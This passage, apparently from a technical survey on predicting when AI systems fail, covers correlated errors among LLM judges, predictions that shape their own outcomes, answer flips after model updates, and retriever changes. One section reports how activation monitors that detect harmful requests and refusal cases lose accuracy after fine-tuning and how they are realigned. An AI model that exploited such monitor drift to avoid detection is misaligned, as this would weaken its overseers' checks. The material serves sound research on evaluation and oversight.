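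Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at whether graders favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity starts from an older one called error consistency:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the older measure, two models agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities each model gives to the options.

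Nine models graded other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the grader, the higher its grade, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is because accurate models tend to be more alike, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after correcting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

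Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and measured the average correlation ρ between the errors of each pair of judges. They convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.56. The three are therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since the error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

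Other panels give similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of automated grader and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of that grader's confident errors.

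Some of this agreement may come from errors in the benchmarks' labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge also made independent mistakes on 4% of items, the judges would appear to be right about 92% of the time. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, because they would usually all reject the faulty labels. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label noise barely changed the correlation for their weaker judges. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of items, so this doesn't show whether label errors inflate the correlation for the leading models.

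The same correlations help predict failures. When two systems fail equally often and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the pass and fail record of one, used alone, predicts the failures of the other with an AUROC of (1 + ρ) / 2. A correlation of 0.42 gives an AUROC of 0.71, without any knowledge of the task or any runs of the second system. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, so a small model's record would predict a leading model's failures barely better than guessing. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, reports that even odd-looking failures on single items recurred across different language models. Shared errors help a predictor transfer to a new system but make a grader less reliable, so an owner should want the old system to resemble the new one and the grader to differ from both.

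Similar doubts apply when a model supplies a predictor's inputs. GPT-4o rated the demands of each item for ADeLe, which used those ratings to predict the failures of several models, including GPT-4o. Shared blind spots could have raised the predictor's score, although the ratings agreed well with human ratings.

Grading answers with tests that run the code, or with answer keys written by people, avoids most of the problem. Where neither exists, people can review the grader's verdicts, but reviewers who see a model's verdict first tend to agree with it. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore proposes that an expert write down what a good answer must contain before any model makes a suggestion. A language model then checks only whether each answer contains those points. This is a prototype, and the model can still make mistakes,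 but these are easier to find than a wrong overall mark.

A cheaper option is to have people label a small random sample and use it to correct the grader's average. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time gets a pass rate of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 72.5%, and the owner can recover the true rate as (0.725 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 70%. The owner then switches to a model that is also right 70% of the time but makes mistakes more like the grader's, so the grader accepts 40% of its wrong answers. The pass rate rises to 78.5%, which the old correction converts to 78%, showing an 8-point gain that doesn't exist. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns generally that a correction may not hold equally well for two models. The owner needs a new human-labelled sample for each version.

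### Predictions that change the outcomes

Once an owner acts on predictions, later outcome labels depend on the predictor as well as the target system. Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer, because doctors use risk scores to decide on treatment.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer patients palliative radiotherapy. It predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they are likely to die soon. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most.

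In an invented example, 70 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 50 of 100 with fast tumours survive six months with treatment. A predictor that rates the fast tumours as riskier has an AUROC of 0.60. If the patients with fast tumours are not treated, only 25 of them survive, and the AUROC rises to 0.73. An analyst who looked only at the AUROC would conclude that the predictor had improved.

An owner of a coding agent could do the same thing by giving fewer steps or a weaker model to tasks with a high predicted risk. More of them would fail, and the predictor would seem right. But if the owner sends risky tasks to a skilled person who completes them, the recorded AUROC falls because the predictor is useful. The owner therefore can't tell from the AUROC after launch whether the predictor helps without also knowing what people did with the predictions.

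Calibration doesn't solve the problem. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and one treatment, that if a predictor is calibrated both before and after launch, either the treatment stayed the same or it made no difference to the patients whose treatment changed. Similarly, if the agent's owner sends tasks to a stronger model and they still fail at exactly the predicted rate, the stronger model isn't helping.

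Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of predictions that influence their target. Ordinary machine learning looks for the predictor θ with the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of data, D. In their theory, the distribution depends on the predictor in use, so they write it as D(θ). A predictor is stable if it has the smallest error on the data that its own use produces:

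θ_stable minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable)) over all θ

Suppose a type of task fails 20% of the time when the agent has its full budget, and the owner cuts the budget as the predicted risk p rises, so that the failure rate becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. A predictor that starts at 20% causes a failure rate of 30%. After retraining on the new outcomes, it predicts 30% and causes a rate of 35%. Further retraining raises the rate to 37.5% and then gradually towards 40%. At 40%, the prediction matches the failure rate, so the predictor is stable and calibrated, but the agent fails twice as often as it would if nobody had used the predictor.

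Perdomo and colleagues also showed that repeated retraining settles down in this way, roughly, if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the predictor. In the example, each round halves the distance to 40%. If the failure rate rose by more than one point for each point of predicted risk, the predictions would instead change by more each round. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, compare stable predictors to echo chambers, because the data an owner collects never contradict them. A stable predictor can also be a poor one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can satisfy a very demanding form of calibration on the outcomes it causes and still have the largest possible error.

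Rerouting flagged tasks can also make a predictor unstable when its owner retrains it. Say 1,000 tasks arrive each week and the predictor flags 200. The agent would fail 100 of those and 100 of the other 800. A person takes over the flagged tasks and completes them all. If the owner retrains the predictor on whether each task was eventually completed, the flagged kind of task looks safe. The new predictor stops flagging those tasks, the agent fails half of them, and the next retraining brings the flags back. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), another survey, lists this kind of oscillation among the known risks, along with inflated performance figures.

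The owner could instead leave the flagged tasks out of the training data. The data would then contain no outcomes for those tasks, and the 100 false alarms a week would stay hidden. After an update, the owner would not find out that the new version can handle the tasks the old one failed.

This is why a random share of flagged tasks has to go through untouched. Suppose the owner lets the agent attempt 5% of them, or 10 a week, and it fails 5. Each attempted task stands for 20 flagged ones, so the 5 failures represent 100. Adding the 100 failures among the 800 unflagged tasks gives an estimate of 200 failures out of 1,000, which is correct. Without the weighting, the owner would count 105 failures in 810 runs, or 13%. The choice has to be random because if staff let through the flagged tasks that look easiest, the agent will fail fewer of them and the weighted estimate will be too low.

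*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) examines how large this share should be for medical risk scores. A larger share makes the updated score better but means more patients are treated without a score. Ten tasks a week would give the agent's owner 100 outcomes in ten weeks, enough to estimate a failure rate of about 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

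The owner of an AI system can often run the agent on a flagged task in an isolated copy of the project, grade the result and discard it, while a person does the real work. This mostly takes computing time, but it doesn't work for tasks whose outcome depends on how customers or live services respond. A hospital can't do the same, because a patient can't both receive a treatment and go without it. It would have to withhold the score's help from some patients to collect the data, which raises ethical problems.

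Untouched cases show whether the predictions are accurate, but not whether using them helps. To test that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the predictor to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. A software company could give the predictor to a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare how many tasks each half completes and at what cost.

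### A test plan

These checks test whether a predictor has learned anything beyond one system's record:

1. Hold out whole systems. Build the predictor without any outcomes from the test system, its close relatives or other versions of it. Compare wrong answers to find relatives that no company has announced.
2. Split the runs. Run each task at least four times, use half of the runs to choose tasks and estimate difficulty, and compute every score on the other half. Include a random sample of all the tasks, and compare the predictor with a run-blind baseline.
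3. Use an independent grader. Prefer automated tests or criteria that people wrote in advance. Have people check a random sample of passes as well as failures, because a shared mistake shows up as a false pass, and repeat the check for each version of the target system.
4. Freeze the forecasts. Before the test runs begin, store the predictions, the grader's instructions and the alarm threshold where nobody can edit them. Once the predictor is in use, score its forecasts of the target system's failures on the random share of cases that it did not affect.

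## What happens to predictors when the model is updated or replaced

A new version of a model can make an old failure predictor wrong in two ways. If the new version is better at everything, the predictor still ranks the tasks correctly, but its failure probabilities are too high. If the new version fails on different tasks, the ranking is wrong too. A modest number of outcomes from the new version is enough to recalibrate the probabilities, but if the ranking is wrong, the predictor needs to be refitted.

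### Higher ability and a changed pattern of failures

The Rasch model makes the difference easy to calculate. In the earlier example, three tasks had difficulties −1, 1 and 3, and a system's ability rose from 1 to 2. The table compares this new version with another that fails equally often overall, but less often on the middle task than on the easy one. The AUROC is for the old version's risk scores over a large set of tasks, split equally among the three difficulties.

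| | Old version | Better at everything | Changed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure, difficulty −1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Chance of failure, difficulty 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Chance of failure, difficulty 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Average failure rate | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| AUROC of the old risk scores | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

A single number can correct the predictions for the version that is better at everything. In the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of failure is difficulty minus ability, so raising ability by 1 lowers the log-odds by 1 for every task. Estimating that shift from new outcomes makes all the probabilities accurate again. Multiplying every probability by 0.7 would also give the right average, but it would put the hardest task's probability of failure at 0.62 instead of 0.73.

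No such correction helps with the changed pattern, because it would leave the ranking unchanged. Both new versions succeed on 65% of the tasks, so average accuracy can't distinguish them, and the owner has to compare results task by task.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, trace the idea to work on image classifiers by Yan and colleagues (2021), which Xie and colleagues (2021) extended to language processing. They measure flips as a share of the old version's successes:

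negative-flip rate = (inputs the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (inputs the old version got right)

Many individual answers can change even when overall accuracy rises only slightly. Between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 2.1 points, or about 63 questions. The new model got 365 questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly, which is 29% of the old model's 1,245 correct answers. It also answered about 428 questions correctly that the old one had gotten wrong. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models had to pick an option without writing out their reasoning.

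Flips alone don't prove that the pattern of failures has changed. In the three-task example, the old version, if run again, would by chance fail 31% of the tasks it passed the first time. The version that is better at every task would still fail 18% of those tasks. According to Sheng and Lu, Cacioli (2026) recommends sampling each version repeatedly instead of relying on single answers.

Sheng and Lu reduced the role of chance by setting the temperature to zero. But if the old model gave the right answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one, almost any update to its weights could still change its answer.

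### Looking for signs of a flip

Sheng and Lu tested whether anything in the models' behaviour identifies the inputs that will flip. They studied five updates, each within one model family: Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2. They treated Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case because accuracy rose by 29 points on average. The table gives the range over the five main updates. Its last two columns show how well low confidence separates flips from answers that stayed right.

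| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative-flip rate | AUROC, new model's confidence | AUROC, old model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29% to 47% | 0.65 to 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3% to 24% | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.54 to 0.68 |
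| MATH (harder maths) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5% to 55% | 0.57 to 0.68 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| HumanEval (code) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% | 0.42 to 0.80 | 0.44 to 0.64 |
| MBPP (code) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.48 to 0.70 |

If failure depended mostly on the task, flips would be the questions that the old model found hardest among those it got right, and its low confidence would identify them. The last column shows that low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but often little better than guessing on code. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the relationship reversed on MMLU-Pro. The AUROC was 0.30, which means that the answers Llama 2 was more confident in were more likely to flip.

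The other signals fall into two groups. Some describe a single model, such as the gap between its scores for the two best options, or how widely it spreads its attention over the text. Others compare the two versions on the same input. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much more probable the new model finds its own answer than the old model does:

likelihood drift = average over the answer's tokens of [log P_new(token) − log P_old(token)]

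If the new model gives each token a probability of 0.8 and the old one gives it 0.4, the drift is log 2, or about 0.69. A related signal compares the two models' probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each step, not just the token in the answer. Representation drift measures the angle between the two models' hidden states. It could be computed for only three of the five updates because it requires both models' hidden states to have the same length.

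A signal can score well just by duplicating the new model's confidence. Sheng and Lu therefore fitted one logistic regression that used only that confidence and another that also used the signal. They defined the signal's added value as the increase in AUROC from the first regression to the second on held-out answers, averaged over five splits of the data.

On MMLU-Pro, confidence was the best predictor and most other signals added nothing. Adding the difference between the two models' probabilities for the answer options raised AUROC by 0.13 to 0.18, but this gain is nearly circular. When the old answer was right, any change of answer counts as a flip, so a signal that detects changed answers detects flips after they have happened. Sheng and Lu report it separately for this reason.

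Comparing versions was more useful for longer answers. On MATH, likelihood drift on the new model's answer raised AUROC by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and by almost nothing for the other two. On MBPP, it helped with four of the five, by up to 0.10. On HumanEval, the change ranged from −0.11 to +0.22, but each update had only 10 to 17 flips. With 17 flips among 67 answers, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, so many of these differences could be noise. Combining several signals rarely did better than using the best one alone.

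Sheng and Lu suggest that the best signal depends on the form of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, and the model's confidence applies directly to it. A program can look fluent and still fail because of one line, so comparing the whole text can add information. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why the same signal helps with one update and hurts with another. On HumanEval, the new model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 for the update to Qwen3 and 0.42 for the update to Gemma 2. An owner who picks the best signal for one update therefore can't rely on it for the next.

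All the models in the five main updates were open, had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase. Current leading systems are much larger and usually reason at length, so their flip rates and the signals that work best for them could be very different. Most providers of closed models also don't reveal the hidden states and full token probabilities needed to compute several of these signals.

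### Sending risky inputs back to the old model

An owner who can identify likely flips could let the old model answer those inputs. The main tests made flips look easier to identify than they are, because they included only questions the old model had answered correctly, and an owner doesn't know in advance which questions those are. When Sheng and Lu used all the questions, the AUROC of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Low confidence still indicates that the new model may be wrong, but the old model was often wrong on the same questions, and switching back to it doesn't help in those cases. The AUROC of likelihood drift sometimes fell less. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, it fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on HumanEval.

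Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model in three cases. Choosing inputs at random would catch about 10% of flips. On GSM8K, with the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, new-model confidence caught 40% of flips and a comparison of token probabilities caught 27%, but using that comparison lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 points. On MBPP, with the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, likelihood drift caught 31% of flips and confidence caught 15%, but using likelihood drift didn't change accuracy. The only clear gain in accuracy was 1.8 points, on HumanEval with the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2.

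The gain on HumanEval is only about three tasks. The comparison signal caught 5 of the 17 flips, so going back to the old model must have lost about two answers that the new model had right. The researchers also chose the signal for each case after seeing the results, so an owner who has to choose beforehand would probably do worse.

Sending selected inputs back to the old model improves accuracy only if they contain more negative flips than new successes. Such inputs are difficult to select when the new model is better overall. In the Qwen3 example on MMLU-Pro, new successes outnumbered negative flips by 428 to 365, so sending back a random selection would lower accuracy. The owner also has to keep the old model running, both to answer the returned inputs and to compute any signal that compares the versions. An owner who only wants to predict when the new model will fail doesn't need to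 know which failures are negative flips.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A probe has a further weakness because it depends on how the model arranges its activations, as well as on which inputs the model fails. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured this on public checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as it learned to write code by reinforcement learning. Their prompts list several names, each with a task, then add distracting words and ask for one name's task. The probe has to identify that task from the model's hidden state.

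The probe was right 86.4% of the time on the model it was trained on. At the last checkpoint, the frozen probe was right 71.4% of the time, and a refitted one 79.2%. Refitting recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The rest of the drop may mean that the hidden state contained less information about the pairing, or that the information had changed to a form that a simple probe misses. The result comes from one training run, and some of the data and code are not public.

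*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested a wider range of updates on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse. Each probe stayed frozen while the model went through one of twelve changes. Some were forms of quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and the others were forms of light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights.

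Quantization did little damage to the probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of the 840 tests, and no probe fell below 0.70. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and about one probe in seven ended below 0.70. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of the personal-information probes, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

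The lost accuracy was mostly recoverable. In a smaller check, retrained probes typically regained 98% of what the frozen ones had lost. Duan also repaired the old probes without any labels, in three steps:

1. Run the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and save both sets of hidden states.
2. Find a matrix A that maps each new hidden state as closely as possible to the old one for the same prompt.
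3. Multiply every later hidden state by A before giving it to the old probe.

This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. A case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. That is a lenient standard, but the personal-information probes regained nearly all of their lost AUROC. The frozen probes had apparently failed because the activations had moved, though the activations still contained the information. Duan could also partly predict the losses before testing the updated model. For kinds of update left out of the predictor's training, predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72.

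These probes detect facts about the prompt, such as whether it contains a phone number, rather than predict failures. Such facts don't depend on the model, so the labels stay correct after an update. A failure probe's labels can become wrong, because the updated model may fail on different questions. Moving the activations back to their old positions doesn't correct those labels, so an owner who repairs a failure probe this way still needs fresh outcomes to check whether the failures have changed.

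### Probes for success across training checkpoints

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested probes that predict success itself. They wanted to track a model's progress during training without running full evaluations, which took about an hour per checkpoint, compared with three minutes for the probe. They sampled eight answers to each of nearly 30,000 questions and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the model's response to the question alone. They then applied the probe to later checkpoints.

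One design, the submodel probe, is a small neural network that takes in the hidden states from every layer. The other, the LoRA probe, predicts success by adding small trained adjustments to the model's own weights. The table gives AUROC averaged over six benchmarks for OLMo3-7B and Apertus-8B. The recent probe for OLMo3 comes from the second-to-last checkpoint tested, and the one for Apertus comes from the final checkpoint.

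| Probe and model | Early probe, same checkpoint | Early probe, final checkpoint | Recent probe, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodel, OLMo3-7B | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| Submodel, Apertus-8B | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 |
| LoRA, OLMo3-7B | 0.674 | 0.568 | 0.632 |

Using an old submodel probe instead of a recent one lowered performance by only about 0.03 on OLMo3, despite more than a million further training steps, and by about 0.04 on Apertus. The LoRA probe was worse from the start and ended not far above chance. Liu and colleagues explain that the LoRA probe learns adjustments to particular weights, and these adjustments stop fitting as the weights change, whereas hidden states change more smoothly.

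That may explain the difference between the two designs, but it can't explain why the probe in the Olmo 3 experiment went stale, because that probe also used hidden states. Several other differences could be responsible. The submodel probe combines every layer, so it depends less on the exact arrangement of any one of them. Ordinary pretraining may also disturb the activations less than reinforcement learning on code does. Finally, the submodel probe could do well by recognising hard questions, which tend to stay hard as training continues, while the Olmo 3 probe had to identify the right task from a prompt with newly made pairs, and the prompt's difficulty would not help with that.

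Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the last explanation. They damaged an OLMo3 checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, which cut the model's average score from 0.498 to 0.292. The submodel probe's average prediction fell only from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third of the real drop. Its AUROC barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.760. As in the Rasch example, the probe still ranked the questions about as well after the model's ability changed, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. A probe that relied mainly on the questions would behave this way. The study has no baseline that uses only the text of the question, so it doesn't show how much the hidden states add.

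### When fine-tuning changes the errors themselves

Refitting a probe doesn't always restore its old score. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied three kinds of light fine-tuning to each of three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. They then trained new probes for each fine-tuned version. The new probes scored higher than the original model's probe in all nine comparisons on TriviaQA, though sometimes by very little, and lower in all nine on Natural Questions, where AUROC for Mistral-7B fell from 0.775 to about 0.73. On SQuAD, whether the new probes scored higher or lower depended on the model.

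Signals taken from the models' answers mostly improved. One of them is how well a model's ten answers to the same question agree. For Qwen2.5-3B on SQuAD, this signal's AUROC rose from 0.61 to about 0.75. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 6.1 points across all models and question sets, so a small change in how often a model fails can come with a large change in how easy the failures are to detect.

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to more uniform answers. After fine-tuning, repeated answers varied less in length, so disagreement between them was more likely to reflect a real difference in content. Showing the original model examples of short answers changed its style but didn't make its answers as uniform. The examples didn't improve detection on TriviaQA or Natural Questions, but they did for most signals on SQuAD, so uniformity is probably not the whole explanation.

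These signals need no training on outcome labels, so they can't become outdated the way a probe does. But an owner still has to choose a threshold for them. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers agree with each other more often in general, a rule such as "send the question to a person if fewer than seven of ten answers agree" will catch fewer errors than before.

### Moving a predictor to a different model

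Replacing one model with another is a larger change than updating it. The monitor Automata, which was no better than chance early in a run when researchers compared runs of the same task, has also had a test of this kind. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Automata from Agent Traces*. The automaton has one state for each type of activity, such as a call to a particular tool, plus a starting state, and an arrow wherever one activity followed another in the recorded runs. Each arrow has a probability, so the monitor can measure how surprising a step is:

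surprise = −log₂ P(next activity | current activity)

A step that follows half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and one that follows one time in sixteen has 4 bits. A classifier predicts failure from these surprises and from what happened in each state, such as how often errors occurred.

Cho and colleagues tested whether a predictor trained on one model's runs works on another model, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had all attempted the same customer-service tasks. The predictor's AUROC averaged 0.877 on the model that supplied its training runs and 0.786 on other models. The average fell less on a telephone company's tasks (0.956 to 0.905) than on an airline's (0.926 to 0.773). The AUROC for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.54 to 0.99, so the average is a poor guide to how well a predictor will work on any particular replacement.

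One automaton built from all four models' runs could also reproduce every step of each model's runs. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. It provides little evidence about failures, though, because both successful and failed runs follow the automaton's arrows. In their tests, how fully a run fitted the automaton predicted failure no better than chance.

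The transfer scores are more relevant, but they pool different tasks that all four models attempted, so the predictor may mostly have learned to recognise hard tasks from the tools an agent called.

Another option is to keep the predictor's own model fixed and replace only the target. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tried this in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. They inserted a few trainable vectors into a model's input and trained them together with an ordinary probe, without changing the model. On TriviaQA, this raised AUROC from 0.762 to 0.856 for Qwen3-8B. They then had Gemma 3 12B and three sizes of Qwen3 judge each other's answers.

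Each detector generally scored best on its own model's answers. This may be because failure depends on the particular system, or because some models' mistakes are easier to detect than others'. Comparing detectors on the same answers controls for that difference in difficulty. In that comparison, the best detector was usually the largest model, Qwen3-32B, whichever model had written the answers. As with the pooled predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained, a detector's ability to get the right answer seems to matter more than its similarity to the model it is judging.

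Because the detector's activations never change, its probe doesn't become outdated when the owner replaces the target model. But smaller detectors were generally worse at judging stronger models, so an old model is a poor choice for judging a much better successor. The approach also still performs poorly on new kinds of questions. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained the Gemma detector on two question sets and tested it on a third, AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.63.

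### Following a weakness from one version to the next

An owner may also want to know whether a particular weakness remains after an update. Repeating single questions that the old version failed is a poor test, because the new version may pass them by luck or fail when the wording changes slightly. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find broader failure modes, which it defines as recurring patterns of failure with a common cause.

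Their program, ProbeLLM, starts from existing test questions and uses a language model to write new ones. At each step it either moves to a new topic or varies a question it has already tried. To choose which question to build on, it scores each candidate by

failure rate so far + β √(log(visits to the parent question) / visits to the candidate)

The first term favours areas where the target model often fails, the second favours areas that the search has hardly explored, and β sets the balance between them. The program can search the web and run code to check the correct answers. It groups the failures by both the question and the type of error. A language model then describes each group by comparing typical failures with similar questions that the target model answered correctly.

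The search adapts to one target model, so its results describe that model. With questions based on MMLU, it reached error rates of 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86% for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the search looks for difficult questions, these rates don't measure how often the models fail on ordinary ones.

A failure mode found in one version may not exist in the next. To check, the owner could write new questions that fit the description of the failure mode, add similar questions that the old version handled well, and run both versions on all of them. Reusing only the old failures would favour the new version, as explained earlier. If the new version still does much worse on the questions that fit the description than on the similar ones, it probably still has the weakness. The owner would need to search the new version separately to find weaknesses that the update introduced.

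### The task view and the system view after an update

The results fit the task view best when the predictor can work from the question or the answer. Submodel probes kept most of their ranking ability through a long stretch of training, and large detectors worked on other models' answers. The results fit the system view best for code, where the old model's confidence poorly predicted which answers would flip, and for simple probes after fine-tuning. But a stale probe is weaker support for the system view than it seems. In Duan's tests, the activations had moved while the property the probe detected stayed the same, so the probe would have gone stale even if the model had kept failing on the same questions.

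Whether a refit would beat the old predictor depends on how many fresh outcomes the owner has. The recent submodel probes were better than the old ones by 0.03 to 0.04, but each was fitted on nearly 30,000 questions. A predictor refitted on 400 outcomes could easily be worse than the old one, so it is often better to keep the old ranking and recalibrate. If the old predictor's AUROC on those 400 outcomes has dropped by 0.10 or more, the pattern of failures or the arrangement of the activations has probably changed. For a probe, the owner can try realigning the activations first, because that needs no labels, and collect more outcomes for a refit if the ranking is still poor.

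## What happens when another component changes

A failure predictor can become outdated even when the language model doesn't change, because its outcome labels also depend on the retriever, the document index, the tools, the scaffold and the grader.

Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time when the retriever supplies the right passage and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The old retriever finds the passage for question A but not for question B, so a predictor is trained to rate B as more likely to fail. A new retriever finds the passage for B but not for A. The model hasn't changed, but the predictor now ranks the two questions in the wrong order. A probe that reads the model's activations before the search results arrive would have the same problem, because its input is the same with either retriever.

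### Replacing the retriever

BM25, a long-established search method, ranks passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Neural retrievers learn from data which passages match a query, so they can find a passage even if it uses different words. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25 with three neural retrievers (BGE-large, E5-large-v2 and SPLADE) on three sets of questions. They counted a query as a success if at least one relevant passage was among the first k results, where k is the depth.

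All three replacements succeeded on more queries than BM25 at every depth tested, but each also failed on some queries that BM25 had handled (negative flips). The table gives the share of BM25's successes that were lost, as a range across the three replacements.

| Questions | First result only | First 10 results | First 50 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 28.6% to 37.5% | 3.9% to 6.1% | 1.6% to 2.3% |
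| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 8.6% to 10.2% | 1.9% to 2.4% | 0.7% to 0.9% |
| FiQA (finance) | 18.0% to 23.0% | 9.2% to 12.4% | 2.4% to 5.8% |

With ten results, BM25 succeeded on 1,600 of the 3,452 Natural Questions queries and failed on 1,852. E5 succeeded on 1,422 of BM25's failures and failed on 63 of BM25's successes, for a total of 2,959 successes and 493 failures. A predictor that flags every query BM25 failed would catch 430 of E5's 493 failures (87%), but it would also flag 1,422 of E5's 2,959 successes (48%). Its AUROC would be 0.70.

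The set of failing queries can change a lot even when the flip rate is low. On HotpotQA, E5 failed on only 2.4% of the queries where BM25 succeeded. But those 156 queries are 47% of the 332 that E5 failed, so a list of BM25's failures would miss nearly half of E5's.

These flips are rarely due to chance, because a retriever normally returns the same ranking each time. Even when Irankhah and Arif only slightly changed one of BM25's two parameters at a time, each altered version lost about 20 of the 1,600 successes on Natural Questions. E5's training data included Natural Questions, so its gains there may be larger than an owner would see on other documents.

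The old retriever's ranking sometimes indicates which successes are at risk. On FiQA, E5 lost 4% of the queries where BM25 ranked a relevant passage first, and 25% of those where BM25 ranked the first relevant passage sixth to tenth. On Natural Questions, the two rates were almost equal, at 3.7% and 4.4%.

### From lost passages to lost answers

Losing a passage doesn't always make the model lose a correct answer. Irankhah and Arif had Qwen2.5-7B answer the flipped HotpotQA questions from each retriever's ten passages. On 33 of the 156 questions (21%), the model was right with BM25's passages and wrong with E5's. The same happened on 1.3% of an equally large random sample of questions for which both retrievers had found a relevant passage. Most flips did no further harm because the model had already answered 121 of the 156 questions wrongly with BM25's passages. It answered 33 of the other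 35 wrongly with E5's.

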